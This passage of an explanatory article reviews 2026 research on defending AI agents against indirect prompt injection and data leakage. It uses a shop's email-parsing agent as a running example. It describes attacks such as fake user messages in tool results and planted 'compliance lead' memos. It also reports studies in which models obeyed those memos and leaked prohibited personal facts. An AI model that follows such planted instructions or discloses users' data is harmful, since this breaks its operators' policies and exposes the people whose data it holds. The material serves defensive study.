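*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) proposes protecting an agent by parsing the results of its tool calls. When the agent calls a tool, a model first lists the data the tool should return, with the format and any limits, such as a date written as YYYY-MM-DD or an age between 0 and 120. After the tool returns its result, the model extracts only the listed data, and the agent sees nothing else. This removes most planted commands, because they don't match the expected formats.

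When a task needs a long text, such as an email to summarise, a second module gives the text to the model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, the model removes the words that triggered the call.

The researchers tested three open models on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks. The attack figures below are for the strongest of their three attacks, a fake message from the user.

| Agent's model | Attack success: no defence | Parsing only | Parsing, then trigger check | Tasks completed without attack: no defence | Parsing only | Parsing, then trigger check |
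|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.5% | 4.5% | 0.5% | 61.9% | 54.6% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.2% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 49.5% | 38.1% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 29.8% | 2.0% | 0.1% | 83.5% | 63.9% | 45.4% |

The combined versions had average attack success rates between 0.00% and 0.34% across all conditions, but these averages count a run with no attack as a zero. Without that run, the highest average is 0.46%, still very low. However, usefulness drops severely. With both modules, Qwen3 32B completed little more than half as many tasks as it did undefended.

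All three attacks were fixed texts containing commands, so the results don't show how examples would affect the parser. The order of the steps gives some protection. The model lists the expected data before it sees the tool's result, so nothing in the result can lengthen the list, and ordinary code could discard any extra entries in the answer. But a result that contains a completed list in the parser's layout might still lead it to copy the wrong values. A format check wouldn't catch a false order number in the right format, or a `true` that should be `false`.

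Yu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness for plain statements. If a user asks an agent to pay Doctor John, and the planted text gives an attacker's address as the doctor's, the parser passes on the well-formed address and the agent pays the attacker, calling only the tool that the user wanted.

### Data a model may read but not pass on

Permission can also depend on where a value goes. A model may need a customer's age for one task but not be allowed to send it to a marketing service. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow such limits when they fill in the fields of a tool call.

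Each prompt contained an invented person's age, gender, income bracket and occupation. The model had to draft material for a product offer in a format with room for all four facts, although the benchmark's policy prohibited using them. In most versions, a planted memo claimed that the facts were required. The memos varied in strength, and in the strongest, a supposed compliance lead ordered the model to include the facts even if another instruction said to leave them out. Five DeepSeek and Claude models received each of 24 combinations of pressure and policy wording once.

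| Policy in the prompt | Sessions that leaked at least one fact |
|---|---|
| None stated | 20 of 30 |
| Use as little data as possible | 18 of 30 |
| These four facts are prohibited | 14 of 30 |
| Prohibited, and this policy overrides memos | 8 of 30 |

Of the 120 sessions, 60 leaked, including 40 of the 90 in which the prompt stated a restriction. Sessions that leaked revealed an average of 3.25 of the four facts. Under the strictest wording, neither DeepSeek model leaked, while the three Claude models leaked in 8 of 18 sessions. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest overall leak rate, with 5 leaks in 24 sessions, but the researchers could recover fields from only 14 of its replies, so its real rate may be higher.

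This attack relied on false claims of authority, not examples. Some leaks may have happened without any such claim, because the weakest version had empty slots and no memo, and the paper doesn't break the results down by pressure level. The lesson for the shop is that a model may break a rule in its prompt. Adding "Never set `refund_approved` from a customer's email" would probably help, but the payment software shouldn't depend on the model following it.

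Dong and colleagues propose a check in ordinary code between the model's reply and the tool. They write the policy as a function:

allow(s, d, p, r, f)

Here s is the source of a value, d the value, p the purpose of the task, r the recipient and f the field. The application must supply all of this information. Model output that labels a field as authorised has no effect. The check was tested on only 12 synthetic sessions. It blocked all 12 prohibited calls in one test, and in another it blocked nine calls and allowed three authorised ones. It detects only exact copies and transformations that a developer has registered, so it could miss a paraphrase.

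### Leaks through free text

Checking field names does little to control what goes into a free-text field. In *ToolPrivacyBench*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this problem without an attacker. They gave nine agents office workflows in which each tool needs only some of the facts. In a clinic, for example, the medical record needs the patient's symptoms but the payment system doesn't. The agents didn't see the policy on which facts each tool should receive, which the researchers used only to score the calls afterwards.

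On the 1,150 synthetic workflows, the agents scored between 92 and 98 out of 100 for completing tasks, but more than 80% of their non-empty `message`, `description` and `work_notes` fields contained at least one fact that the receiving tool didn't need. Agents leaked facts most often in tickets. They did so in 51% of the cases where a fact was available and the ticket tool shouldn't have received it, compared with 35% for messages handing work to another team.

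The benchmark concerns who may read a fact, not who may set a field, but it is still relevant because the shop's `issue` field is also free text in a ticket. If the prompt includes stored examples written by other customers, those customers' details could end up in the field. The field could also contain a claim such as "Refund approved by the manager". No program should treat that text as a decision, and the staff's screen should make clear that it is a summary of the customer's words.

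### Checking values against their source

*GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines the contents of fields as well as their names. In its experiments, a web agent fills in a form using a summary the user provided. The form asks for something missing from the summary, so the agent may search the user's account or private files and then submit other information it found there. Text on the form encourages this by presenting extra details as helpful, so the site doesn't need to plant a command.

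The defence runs just before submission. A second language model, GPT-5.5, compares each field with the user's summary and clears any optional field whose content it can't derive from that summary. It never clears required fields, because doing so could make the task fail.

The researchers ran three agent models on four tasks, ten times each. A score for disclosing too much about the user, which combines how many kinds of data the agent revealed with how sensitive they were, fell from 32.4% to 1.2%. The share of other people's details that the agents disclosed fell from 43.9% to 1.4%. The task success rate stayed at 65.0% because the check never changes a required field.

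Cheong and colleagues trace the remaining leaks to that exemption. In the job application, for example, GPT-5.4 put an employer's name and a job title into the required field for professional experience, although neither was in the summary.

The shop could check its tickets in a similar way, but a direct copy would fail. OpenAI's Structured Outputs makes every field required, so the exemption would cover `refund_approved` too. Even without the exemption, the check could pass a false approval if Dana's email contained a ticket with `"refund_approved": true`, because the value would be derivable from her email. The comparison shows only that a value appears in the source, so the shop also needs its permission list to determine whether the source may set the field.

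The comparison, used with that list, would catch an order number that the parser copied from a stored example, because plain code can search the email for the number and wouldn't find it. To check `issue`, the shop would need a language model to judge whether the summary matches the email, and that model would read the same invented tickets as the parser.

### What the checks cost

The shop's developer has to write policies for four fields and two kinds of caller, which takes eight decisions. *ToolPrivacyBench* needed nearly 220,000, one for each combination of a fact and a tool. When two people independently labelled a sample of about 22,000, they agreed on 93%, so even people working from the same guidelines will dispute some permissions. A large company should expect mistakes and deny permission by default. If no caller may set a new field until someone grants permission, a forgotten entry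 leaves the field empty, which a user will probably report. With the opposite default, customers could set the field for months before anyone noticed.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that their patterns also stop an agent from doing arbitrary tasks, and consider this a reasonable trade-off for security. The loss of flexibility matters very little to the shop, because nobody wants its parser to do anything else. It matters more for an assistant that has to decide what to do next from what it has just read, since a plan fixed in advance can't adapt.

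Asking a person to confirm each risky action restores some flexibility, but tired reviewers approve things they shouldn't. Cheong and colleagues add that a reviewer at the end of the process sees a form that already looks complete. An employee who approves refunds should therefore see the original email and the order record next to the parser's summary.

Permitted fields can still contain false values. The shop can take `customer_name` from the customer's account when she is logged in, and check that the order belongs to that account before attaching the ticket to it. But it can't look up whether the kettle's lid is really cracked, so an employee has to judge that, as she would if Dana had phoned.
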